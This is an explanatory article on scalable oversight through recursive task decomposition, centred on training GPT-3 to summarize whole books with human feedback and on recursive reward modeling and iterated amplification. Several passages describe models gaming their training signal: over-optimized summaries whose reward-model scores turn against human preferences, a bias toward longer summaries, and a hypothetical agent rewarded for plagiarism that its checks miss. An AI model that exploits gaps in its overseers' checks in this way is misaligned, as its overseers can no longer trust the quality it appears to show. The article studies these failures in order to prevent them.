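# Recursive task decomposition for summarizing and evaluating long documents

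## Why supervise a model by splitting up its task?

Recursive task decomposition is a way to train and check an AI model on work that is too long or too complicated for a person to judge as a whole. Researchers split the work into parts, and split those parts again where necessary, until a person can check each piece. Models trained on the pieces then help people with the larger task. The approach is a form of scalable oversight, which means giving a model a reliable training signal on work that people cannot easily judge unaided. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of making good use of limited human attention. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it for supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both definitions and reports no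 documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Suppose a developer asks a labeler, a person paid to judge model outputs, which of two summaries of a novel is better. In one, the heroine turns down an inheritance, and in the other, she never hears of it. Both read smoothly. A labeler who hasn't read the novel can't tell which is right, or whether both leave out an important event, such as a murder. The labeler could read the book, but in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated that this makes each data point more than 50 times as expensive as it was when they split up the task to train a model to summarize whole novels.

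### How human comparisons become a training signal

For some tasks, such as playing Go, a program can score the result and a model can learn from that score. For a summary, the training signal has to come from people, who can either write examples for the model to imitate (behavioral cloning) or judge what the model produces. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the training objective for imitation doesn't distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model to reproduce bad examples along with good ones.

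By judging a model's attempts, people can also supervise tasks that they can recognize but cannot perform. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip they preferred. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to define with a scoring formula. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

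From choices like these, researchers train a reward model: a model that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer, and whose score then serves as the goal in further training. It gives each output a number r, and the gap between two numbers sets the predicted chance that a person will choose output A over output B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, a person is equally likely to pick either. If A's score is one point higher, the chance that a person picks A is 73 percent, and if it is two points higher, the chance is 88 percent. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

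Stiennon and colleagues applied the recipe to short summaries of Reddit posts, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Their reward model stood in for the labelers during reinforcement learning, in which the summarizing model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the summarizing model toward outputs that score higher. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* puts the number of rounds at 1 million, far beyond what the labelers could have read. The full reward also includes a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point:

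R = r − β log(π_new / π_start)

Here π_new and π_start are the probabilities that the current and original versions of the model give to the summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, for which the scores are unreliable. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

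ROUGE, the usual automatic measure for summaries, is cheaper than human evaluation. It measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference. A summary that swaps the murderer and the victim shares nearly all its words with the correct one, so ROUGE can give both similar scores. (The larger of the two main reward models that Stiennon and colleagues tested scored the correct version higher in 97 percent of such role reversals.) ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57 percent of the time on the output of imitation-trained models, but only about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, on the output of the better models trained with feedback. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) had already found, on 2,500 news summaries with human ratings, that ROUGE could hardly identify the ones people liked. For a novel, someone also has to read the book to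 write the reference.

A reward model is also a proxy, though a better one. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized heavily against an early version of their reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. New human comparisons can correct such a reward model, as long as labelers can still tell which output is better. They can do this for Reddit posts, which take about a minute to read.

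### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* as a way to keep using human feedback when people can no longer judge a model's output alone. Their examples include machine code, which is too technical for a person to judge, a corporate network, which is too complicated, and a new gene in an ecosystem, whose effects take too long to appear. Each model is trained on feedback from people who have help from models already trained, by the same method, on simpler tasks.

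The procedure starts with an agent A₁ (any model that acts or produces something) whose work a person can judge without help. The user gives feedback, a reward model learns from it, and reinforcement learning trains A₁ on the reward. A₁ then helps the user judge A₂, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps the user judge Aₖ. The help might be background information, a summary of a large amount of data, or the solution to a sub-problem that the user has separated out, but the user still makes the final judgment. Leike and colleagues add that in practice it might make more sense to train all the agents together, and that they might even be copies of one model.

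Their leading example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it directly, the user would have to read and assess each whole novel, which is slow and expensive. So an assistant extracts the plot, checks spelling and grammar, summarizes how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires much less writing. Most educated people could do it. The assistant also learns these jobs by reward modeling.

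The fantasy-author example includes book summarization as a subproblem. A user who has not read the novel cannot tell whether the assistant's plot summary is correct, so whoever trains the assistant also needs help, perhaps from a model that summarizes single chapters.

### What the proposal needs

Leike and colleagues state the assumptions behind this approach, and later researchers have doubted whether they hold. One assumption is that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. As evidence, they cite peer review, in which a large network of reviewers routinely assesses papers that took expertise and hard work to write. Targeted help can make judging easier still. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second model points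 out a possible flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly decide whether it is one.

Checking an output is not always easier than producing it. When the output is a bare yes or no, checking it may take as much work as finding it. Leike and colleagues reply that the advantage returns if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. Writing a summary of a novel and judging it unaided both require reading the whole book, which is most of the work. Judging the summary takes little work only if something else has already handled the reading.

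Each helper's task must also be simpler than the task it helps to judge, and lie in a narrower domain. Otherwise, splitting up the work never produces a task that a person can judge alone. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company where each manager assesses only their direct reports, with help from other teams, so that the company can take on work that no single person could do or even evaluate quickly. The comparison is fair, but it also points to a risk, because companies commonly go wrong when two departments each leave something important to the other.

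The split also has to cover every aspect of quality that matters. If the assistants report on a story's plot, grammar, characters and prose, but nobody checks for plagiarism, training does nothing to discourage it. Training may well encourage plagiarism if the stolen chapters have good prose. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a way of splitting the evaluation while another looks for aspects it omits, or that users could judge a split by its results in the real world, but they tested neither idea. Seven years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still identified the method's difficulty as deciding which simpler subproblems to train the helpers on.

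If the conditions hold, the case for trusting the agent at the top of the chain resembles a proof by induction. Such a proof shows that a statement is true of the number 1, and that whenever it is true of k − 1 it is also true of k, so it is true of every whole number from 1 up. Here, the first step is that ordinary human feedback makes A₁ aligned, meaning that it behaves as its user intends. The inductive step is that if Aₖ₋₁ is aligned, the user and Aₖ₋₁ together can judge Aₖ well enough to align it too. Leike and colleagues' argument assumes a limit on how far errors accumulate.

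A great deal hangs on that bound. In arithmetic the truth of a statement passes from one number to the next undiminished, whereas a trained model is only ever approximately right. Leike and colleagues give no formula for this, but a toy one makes the stakes visible. Suppose that each level adds a fresh error ε and passes on a fraction a of the error it inherited:

eₖ = a·eₖ₋₁ + ε, with e₁ = ε

If a is one half, the total error stays below 2ε however long the chain. If a is 1, the error after k levels is kε, and if a is greater than 1, the error grows exponentially. In 2018, Leike and colleagues called it an important open question whether a narrow helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent or whether the training process could reduce them. They thought that ensembles of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, might help reduce them. The question matters more as the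 chain gets longer, because at every level the user does a smaller share of the judging and the helpers fill in more of the detail.

### Iterated amplification

Recursive reward modeling is a variant of iterated amplification, which had appeared a month earlier. In iterated amplification, researchers build a training signal for a hard task from many model-assisted answers to easier subtasks, train a model on that signal, and repeat. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method with a human expert H and a model X. H breaks a question into subquestions, gives them to copies of X, and assembles an answer from the results. Amplify^H(X) denotes this team of H and several copies of X. X then learns to predict the team's answers, which makes its copies more useful to H and so improves the answers X learns from next. At first,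 X answers at random and H can handle only the easiest questions. Once X learns to answer those, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and the process repeats.

To compare two designs for a city's transit system, H might ask copies of X separately about usefulness, cost and risk, split the question of cost into construction and maintenance, and weigh the answers at the end. The weighing involves value judgments, which X will hopefully learn along with the facts. The split does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do only 10 percent better than a single copy, X can still learn from them. But the method does require a person who can coordinate several copies so that they do better than one.

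In the version of amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, H splits the question itself, and X learns to reproduce the team's answers. In recursive reward modeling, the user splits only the task of evaluation. Aₖ may write its novel by any method, and the user gives feedback on the result. Leike and colleagues therefore describe their scheme as iterated amplification with reward modeling in place of supervised learning or imitation. They acknowledge that imitating an expert's reasoning step by step might yield agents that are easier to interpret and trust, but suspect that it might not compete on cost and performance.

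In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) compare ways of supervising a model to classes in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Tasks that a person can do correspond to P, the problems a computer can solve quickly. Tasks whose results a person can check correspond to NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. The recursion in amplification corresponds to PSPACE, which contains both classes and which most theorists believe is larger. A judge of modest ability could then, in principle, supervise answers to far harder questions, although they stress that these are "analogies only".

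The 2018 experiments were much more modest. Christiano and colleagues trained X on five toy problems with exact answers. One was to find where a given item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated k times. This can be split into two steps: find where the item lands after half the repetitions, then find where it lands after the other half, starting from there. A hand-written program did the splitting in place of a human. X learned the five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, and the program had to supply only 6,000 to 24,000 splitting decisions per task, while direct training used tens of millions of correct answers. On the shuffle problem, the program and X together were slightly less accurate at each depth than X alone was one level down, because they needed several of X's answers to be right at once.

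Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. Over the next few years, other researchers tried similar ideas on questions in ordinary language. According to Wu and colleagues, that work used only one step of splitting, whereas a long novel needs several.

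## How was a model trained to summarize whole books?

Wu and colleagues used a short program to split each book into consecutive pieces and trained a language model to write the summaries. In the general form of task decomposition, a model would have to learn both to break a task into subtasks and to complete the task using the subtasks' answers. A program can split a book without understanding it, so this model only had to learn the second skill.

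### The splitting algorithm

If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it directly. If it is too long, the program cuts it into chunks, has the model summarize each chunk in order, joins the summaries, and has the model summarize those. A chunk may itself be too long, in which case the program treats it the same way. In pseudocode:

```
summarize(text, depth):
    if text is short:
        input = text
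    else:
        chunks = split text into parts of similar length
        input = ""
        for chunk in chunks, in order:
            input = input + summarize(chunk, depth + 1)
    context = most recent summaries in record[depth]
    summary = model(context, input)
    add summary to record[depth]
    return summary

summarize(whole book, 0)
```

Each call produces one summary, and together the calls form a tree with the summary of the whole book at the top. Leaf tasks summarize the original text, while composition tasks summarize a string of summaries from the level below. A node's height is its longest distance down to a leaf, so leaves have height 0. Its depth is its distance from the top, so the final summary has depth 0.

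Hand-written rules strip out publishing details at the front and back of the book. The program tries to cut at chapter breaks or blank lines but doesn't always succeed. A random seed shifts the cuts, so changing the seed gives a different tree and often a noticeably different summary of the same book from the same model.

### Why earlier summaries come along

A passage from the middle of a novel rarely makes sense alone, because the reader needs to know details such as who "she" is. So the program puts earlier summaries from the same depth, in order, at the start of each task's input. Wu and colleagues call these summaries the previous context. For example, to summarize pages 5 and 6, the model receives the text of those pages and the summaries of pages 1 to 4. Higher up, the third composition task at a given depth includes the summaries from the first two.

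The fine-tuned GPT-3 models had a window of 2,048 tokens, which was too small to hold all the earlier pages of a book. (A token is a word or piece of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word.) The window had to hold the previous context, the text to summarize and the new summary. In a leaf task, the passage took up about 600 tokens and 128 were reserved for its summary, which left about 1,320 for previous context, or ten summaries of the maximum length. The team also tried including the original text of earlier passages. It contained more information than the summaries, but the results were worse because too little of it fitted.

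When the earlier summaries don't all fit, the program drops the oldest first. By the middle of a novel, the context for a leaf task covers perhaps the previous ten or fifteen chunks, a small part of the story so far. If a character leaves in chapter 2 and returns in chapter 20, the context may no longer include any information about who they are.

Context windows have since grown almost five-hundredfold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* overview, from September 2026, lists a window of 1 million tokens, enough for several novels. With a window that size, the 2021 model could have taken in a whole book. The labelers would still have had to read it, though, so splitting the task helped them as well as the model.

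Every task in the tree has the same format: the earlier summaries, a separator line, the text to summarize, and "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which Reddit users put before a summary. This let one model handle every height. The team had first trained separate models for the leaves and for height 1, but found that a single model did better.

### One book through the tree

On average, the program split a book into about 200 leaves of about 600 tokens each. That is about 120,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words, nearly sixty times what the model's context window could hold.

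The model first writes a summary of at most 128 tokens for each leaf. The program joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarizes each group in at most 192 tokens. That takes about 20 tasks at height 1. Above that, the program joins up to 8 summaries at a time, so 20 summaries need three tasks at height 2, each with a limit of 384 tokens. A last task at height 3 combines those three summaries into one with the same limit, a little under 300 words. The table shows these steps for such a book, assuming every summary is as long as the rules allow.

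| Height | Tasks | Input per task (tokens) | Longest summary (tokens) | All summaries together (tokens) | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | 200 | 600 | 128 | 25,600 | 4.7 times |
| 1 | 20 | 1,280 | 192 | 3,840 | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 3 | 1,152 to 1,344 | 384 | 1,152 | 3.3 times |
| 3 (whole book) | 1 | 1,152 | 384 | 384 | 3 times |

From bottom to top, the book shrinks by a factor of about 310. Wu and colleagues aimed for a factor of 5 to 10 at each step, and less at the top, where there may be only two or three summaries to join. The factors in the table are lower than that at most heights because real summaries seldom reached their limits. The team doubled the highest limit from 192 to 384 tokens partway through the project, but typical summaries stayed much closer to 192. This matters when rebuilding the system, because eight summaries of 384 tokens would total 3,072 tokens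 and overflow the window.

A longer book needs more leaves and sometimes another level. With the largest groups allowed, a tree of height 3 can hold 13 × 8 × 8 = 832 leaves, or about 500,000 tokens, and each further level multiplies this capacity by eight. Most books needed a tree of height 3, and a few needed height 4 or more.

OpenAI also published some finished trees. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts for *Romeo and Juliet*, which is short enough for a tree of height 2. The play's 25,433 words became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then 7 summaries totaling 692 words, then a single summary of 116 words. The three steps shrank the text by factors of 4.4, 8.4 and 6. Readers can trace any sentence in the final summary back to the scene it came from. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) acknowledges that the sample books were part of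 GPT-3's original training data, so the play isn't a fair test of the model.

### What the labelers looked for

Wu and colleagues gave their labelers three main criteria, which applied both when they wrote summaries and when they compared them:

- Coverage: the summary includes the important information and leaves out small details.
- Accuracy: everything in it faithfully reflects the passage.
- Coherence: it makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the passage.

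A fourth criterion, abstraction, mattered mainly higher in the tree. Where possible, a summary should describe larger arcs and themes instead of listing events. Labelers decided how much weight to give abstraction. At every height, they compared the summary only with the text the model had received for that task, not with the whole book.

Each summary was meant to flow on from the previous context, since the program might later join the two, and to make clear whom each pronoun referred to. Labelers preferred the present tense, marked doubts in square brackets, as in "[maybe]", and used a line break for a change of scene. If a leaf contained only publishing details, the correct summary was empty.

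Training needed a separate rule for summary length. In earlier work on Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues found that their models learned to write longer summaries, and that length accounted for about a third of the advantage their 6.7-billion-parameter model gained from human feedback. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time. Training a summarizing model against such a reward model encourages it to use all the space available.

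Wu and colleagues told labelers to judge a summary by how well it used its length. If one summary had 100 tokens and another had 200, the longer one was expected to contain more, and it would lose if it used the extra 100 tokens on unimportant details such as the weather. With this instruction, the team found that length had no significant effect on judged quality. The hard limits on length still applied, and the program cut off any text beyond them before labelers saw the summary.

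Many of the labelers had already worked on the Reddit project, and the team trained them in a similar way. In that project, Stiennon and colleagues had new labelers judge a shared set of summaries, showed them where the researchers had chosen differently and why, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, so the disagreement probably came more from the difficulty of the judgments than from careless labeling.

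### The training loop

The training books came from GPT-3's training data, were mostly fiction, and averaged more than 100,000 words. Wu and colleagues told labelers to skip books without a narrative because they wanted a hard task and expected stories to be the hardest to summarize.

Each round begins by building a tree, in which the program splits a book and the best models available so far write the summaries. The team then picks a node to train on. If the node is a composition task, its input is the summaries a model has already written for the nodes directly below it. People could have written those lower summaries, but that would have been prohibitively expensive.

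In the first rounds, a labeler read each input and wrote a good summary of it. The team varied the suggested target length, usually between half the limit and the full limit, so that the model would train on summaries of a range of sizes. Behavioral cloning on these demonstrations made each next token of the labeler's summary more probable. The rest of the training started from the resulting supervised model.

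Next, labelers compared pairs of summaries that the model had written from the same input and picked the better one in each pair. The model chose its words with enough randomness that the summaries differed. Much of the labelers' work was reading the passage, so they usually saw three summaries of it and compared them in pairs.

The reward model learns from these choices. In Stiennon and colleagues' recipe, which the book project followed closely, it starts as a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that produces a single number, r. For each comparison, training reduces this quantity:

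loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(other)))) ]

The expression in square brackets is the predicted chance that a person would make the same choice as the labeler. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred summary scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training raises the preferred summary's score relative to the other's. Afterwards, the team shifted the reward model's scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score therefore means that a summary scored above the average demonstration.

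Reinforcement learning then trains the summarizing model against these scores, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model gets a score only when the summary is complete, so PPO uses a second network to work out which words helped. This network, the value function, estimates the final reward from an unfinished summary. Wu and colleagues found that it helped to start the value function from the reward model's weights. Most runs lasted 150,000 episodes (attempts at a single summary), and the longest lasted 200,000.

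The reward also includes the penalty for drifting away from the supervised model, β log(π_new / π_start). The team set β to 0.02 for most runs. Suppose training has made each token of a 100-token summary about 1.65 times as likely as it was under the supervised model. The logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, so the log ratio for the whole summary is about 50 and the penalty is about one point on the reward model's scale. With the β of 0.05 used for the Reddit summaries, the penalty would have been about two and a half points, so the lower value let the book model change more.

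The penalty is also meant to stop the model from settling on one kind of summary and repeating it. Wu and colleagues saw something like this when they started a new round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's model. The model came to favor summaries that opened with a character's name followed by "reflects". After that, they started each round from the latest supervised model and measured drift from it too. They preserved the improvements from earlier rounds by keeping every demonstration and comparison and training on all of them.

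Each node is its own episode, and no reward passes between nodes. When the model writes ten leaf summaries and then combines them, these count as eleven episodes, each with its own reward. The team chose this because labelers had judged the nodes one at a time. It keeps training simple, but a leaf summary gets no extra reward for being useful further up the tree. If the model leaves out a locked drawer in chapter 1 that turns out to matter in chapter 30, no later reward corrects the omission.

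### From the first pages to the full tree

In the worked example's tree, 200 of the 224 tasks are leaves, and the other 24 depend on the summaries they produce. Early in training those summaries were poor, so the model would have learned little from labelers' comparisons of higher-level summaries based on them. Wu and colleagues therefore started at the beginning of each book and worked up the tree in three phases.

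The first phase used only the first leaves, the 10 to 13 leaf tasks whose summaries feed the first composition task. In the worked example, these tasks cover about the first 5 percent of the book. During reinforcement learning, the model summarized the passages in order, using its summaries of earlier passages as context for later ones.

Once those summaries looked reasonable, the team moved on to the first subtree, which adds the composition task directly above the first leaves. They collected data for the two heights separately so they could decide how much of each to train on. A model at this stage had trained only on the opening of books, but it could already handle the rest of the tree.

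The third phase covered the full tree. To choose a task for labelers, the program picked a depth at random and then a node at that depth. In the worked example, choosing among all nodes equally would have produced a leaf about nine times out of ten and the final summary only once in 224 draws. For reinforcement learning, the program picked a composition task in the same way. The model wrote new summaries for the nodes just below it, then combined them. Its other inputs came from trees already written by earlier models, since writing a complete new tree for every attempt would have taken far more computation.

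The team moved from one phase to the next when they judged the models "good enough" at the earlier tasks. They call these decisions ad hoc.

The researchers also regretted a shortcut from the first phase, when labelers usually worked through a book's opening passages in one sitting. This saved time because the labelers already remembered the story, but it meant they had seen more of the book than the model had. A summary could seem clear to a labeler because of something on an earlier page that was missing from the model's input. For a while, the reward model even received different previous contexts for two summaries that labelers had compared using the same context.

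### Rebuilding the system

OpenAI did not release the model, its code or its training data. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils model that can summarize books of any length*, a spokesperson said the company had no plans to make the model publicly available or open source. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment can easily write the splitting program, but would also have to collect new demonstrations and comparisons, which is difficult.

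In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Reddit work's training loop from scratch with the openly available Pythia models and released their code and trained models. They used a single learning rate for all three stages (imitation, reward model and reinforcement learning) and repeated the training with four random seeds. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

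Huang and colleagues also list more than 20 details that descriptions of the method tend to leave out. One affects whether a model learns to stop writing. Training examples differ in length, so programmers fill up the shorter ones with a padding token that training ignores. Programmers commonly use the end-of-text marker as padding, but then training also ignores the real end of each summary, and the model often keeps writing. In the book system, the program would cut such a summary off at the length limit and pass the fragment up the tree. Huang and colleagues also use the reward model's score only at the end marker. Its scores at earlier words are almost always negative, even for a summary that ends with a positive score.

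Wu and colleagues would have used smaller leaves from the start. Reward modeling worked less well on 600-token passages with summaries of up to 128 tokens than it had on Reddit posts, whose summaries were under 48 tokens, and they think they might have seen progress much sooner with shorter passages. But cutting the leaves to 300 tokens would double their number to 400 for the same book, and the model would have more summaries to combine at the higher levels.

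## How good were the summaries, and how much human work did they save?

Wu and colleagues tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book-rating site Goodreads, which came out too late to be in GPT-3's training data. Each model wrote three summaries per book, with the text divided into chunks at different places each time. Two labelers read each book, and each wrote a summary of it. They then rated each other's summaries and the models' summaries from 1 to 7, overall and for accuracy, coverage, coherence and abstraction. The two labelers agreed on the relative quality of the models' summaries nearly 80 percent of the time, about as often as labelers and researchers had agreed on summaries of Reddit posts.

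More than 5 percent of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6, which OpenAI described as similar to the average human-written summary. Five percent is about six of the 120 summaries, three for each of 40 books. More than 15 percent scored 5, and roughly four in five scored 4 or lower. The model's average score was well below the average for human-written summaries.

One of the summaries that scored 6 was of *Dear Edward*, a novel about a boy who is the only survivor of a plane crash. The summary covers the crash, his move to his aunt and uncle's home, the money he gives away and his return to the crash site. The best human-written summary of the book scored 6.7. The model's summary also got a 6 for accuracy, though it seems to contain a mistake. In it, a man named Mark writes to tell Edward that he has left him $7.3 million. According to the human summary, Mark was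 a passenger on the plane, and his brother gave Edward the money.

The model's summary of *In an Instant* scored 2. In the novel, a girl named Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost, while her best friend Mo survives. In the summary, Mo dies in the crash but appears at a wedding two paragraphs later. Someone who hadn't read the book could notice the contradiction, but couldn't tell that Finn was the one who died.

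The models did better on nonfiction, although they had trained mostly on novels. The six nonfiction books among the 40 ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating. Six books aren't much evidence, but the result fits the team's expectation that stories would be the hardest to summarize.

### Comparisons against imitation

Wu and colleagues also tested how much reinforcement learning added to behavioral cloning, which trains a model only to imitate human summaries. At 175 billion parameters, the models trained with reinforcement learning got significantly higher ratings than the imitation model, and at 6 billion the gain was smaller. The team gave the imitation models a slight advantage by trying three settings for how randomly those models chose words and reporting the best result. One of the larger imitation model's summaries of *Dear Edward* mostly repeated one sentence and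 scored 1.

The reinforcement learning models in this comparison had trained on far more human data and might have won for that reason alone. So the team ran a second experiment with 6-billion-parameter models, controlling the number of labels. To save labelers' time, they used only the first leaf tasks from each book.

The researchers trained three models by imitation, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 human-written summaries, or demonstrations. They then gave the first two models a round of reinforcement learning, using about as many comparisons as demonstrations for each. The model trained on 5,000 of each did about as well as imitation on 10,000 demonstrations, and the model trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than imitation on 20,000. By then, additional demonstrations helped less and less, while comparisons still helped a lot.

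Comparisons also took less time than demonstrations. For a leaf task, a labeler needed about 2.5 minutes to read the passage and 4 minutes to write a summary, or 6.5 minutes in all. Comparing two summaries took about 1.5 minutes after the reading, and labelers usually made three comparisons per passage. In practice, a comparison took 1.8 minutes, including reading. At these rates, 20,000 demonstrations take about 2,170 hours, while the 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons behind the better model take about 1,380 hours, roughly a third less.

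This is a little surprising, because a choice between two options gives the model at most one bit of information, while a summary written as a demonstration may contain thousands. But a comparison is about something the model has just written, and a demonstration may mostly repeat what the model can already do.

The experiment was a fairer test than the earlier one on Reddit posts because the same trained labelers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. In the earlier experiment, the models imitated whatever summaries Reddit users had written. On a leaf task, the labeler reads the whole passage and judges the summary without help, so the result is about ordinary human feedback and doesn't test decomposition.

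### How far did training on the first pages carry?

Wu and colleagues also tested something more directly relevant to scalable oversight by comparing models trained on the full tree with models trained only on the first subtree. The two did about equally well on the 40 books. A model trained only to summarize the opening pages and combine those summaries at one level could summarize the rest of the book and combine summaries two levels higher than anything in its training.

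If people can supervise a model only up to a certain level of difficulty, its good behavior has to carry over to the levels above. In the book experiment it did, without the team collecting labels at those levels.

This is limited evidence because the step up was easy. Every task involved shortening a text, and a model that can combine ten summaries of a few pages each has most of the skills it needs to combine eight summaries of longer passages. Moving from checking single functions to judging the design of a large program would be a much bigger change.

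People relied most on model-written summaries when labeling tasks higher in the tree, where they had to judge long stretches of a book. Adding those labels brought no measurable improvement. The last 175-billion-parameter model to train on the full tree was even noticeably worse than the one before it, and the team could not fully explain why. They had noticed the drop before the final test and decided then to use the earlier model for their main results.

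### Scores against reference summaries

Reading 40 books takes a lot of work, so the team also used two existing benchmarks. One of them, *BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021), pairs public-domain novels, plays and stories with human-written summaries. Its full-book part has 405 pairs, in which the books average about 113,000 tokens and the summaries about 1,170.

The benchmark scores a model's summary by its similarity to the human one. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even with other words in between. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced a measure that also counts similar meanings. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on context, then matches each word in one summary with the closest word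 in the other. So "wed" can count toward "married", which ROUGE would not count as a match.

The table gives the scores from Wu and colleagues. The extractive oracle is a point of comparison with an unfair advantage, because it uses the human summary to pick the sentences from the book that match it best.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive oracle | 46.6 | 9.2 | 18.3 | 0.082 |
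| BertExt (picks sentences from the book) | 36.7 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 0.028 |
| T5, fine-tuned on BookSum | 39.5 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 0.060 |
| 6B, full tree | 36.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 0.125 |
| 175B, full tree | 41.5 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 0.182 |
| 175B, first subtree | 43.2 | 10.6 | 17.1 | 0.178 |

The 175-billion-parameter models achieved the best results on the benchmark at the time, beating the earlier systems by about 2 to 4 points on the ROUGE measures and by a wide margin on BERTScore. However, the earlier systems were weak baselines. Kryściński and colleagues had trained them on single paragraphs. To summarize a book, each system summarized every paragraph separately, then joined the summaries to which it assigned the highest confidence. Kryściński and colleagues presented this work as a starting point and expected others to develop better methods.

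The BookSum scores are for summaries from one level below the top, which the team joined together and submitted because the final summaries were much shorter than the human ones. The scores therefore don't measure whether the last composition task improved or worsened the summaries.

Kryściński and colleagues doubted that such measures suit long summaries that reword the source. They called ROUGE inadequate for these summaries and included BERTScore partly to draw attention to its problems. They also hired people to rate the summaries, but for chapters and whole books the raters judged only fluency and coherence, because judging accuracy or relevance would have meant reading the books. *References Matter* (2025) later found little or no correlation between automatic scores and human ratings of individual summaries on two datasets. The correlations were weaker on the dataset with summaries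 by large language models.

### Answering questions from the summaries

Another way to test whether a summary contains the important facts is to see whether a reader can answer questions about the book from it. For *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) collected 46,765 questions and answers about 1,567 books and movie scripts. The people who wrote the questions had seen only Wikipedia plot summaries, which kept them from asking about details on a single page. In the harder version of the test, a system has to find the answers in the full text.

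Wu and colleagues gave their model's summaries to a separate question-answering model with 3 billion parameters, which had no special training for this test. It scored 21.0 on ROUGE-L using summaries from one level below the top, and 18.5 using only the final summary, since a few hundred words can't contain the answers to 30 questions. The model trained on the first subtree again did slightly better than the one trained on the full tree, with 21.6. The best earlier system, which searched the book separately for each question, had reached 32.0 with about a hundredth of the parameters. OpenAI corrected its announcement after learning of earlier work with better results.

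The team also put the question into every task in the tree, so that the model looked for relevant facts at every level. They checked 100 of the resulting final summaries and found the correct answer in 29, compared with 10 when the model wasn't given the question in advance. The model can therefore find much of what a general summary leaves out if it is told what to look for, but the whole tree has to run again for each question.

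While doing this, the researchers noticed that many questions seemed to be about a different book from the one in the dataset. Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025), in *LiteraryQA*, later checked the 177 books in the test set and found eight with the wrong text. After removing these, along with plays and texts that weren't stories, they used a language model to correct the questions and answers, and it changed 38 percent of them, often only slightly. They also found that measures based on shared words, including ROUGE-L, did poorly at ranking systems as people would. Because of these problems, a gap of two or three points on this test doesn't mean much.

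### Reading or remembering?

The most awkward result came when Wu and colleagues showed the original GPT-3 a few sample questions and answers, then asked it the NarrativeQA questions without giving it any summary or text. It got the best results yet on every measure except ROUGE-L, where it came extremely close. GPT-3 had evidently learned the plots of many of these books and films in training.

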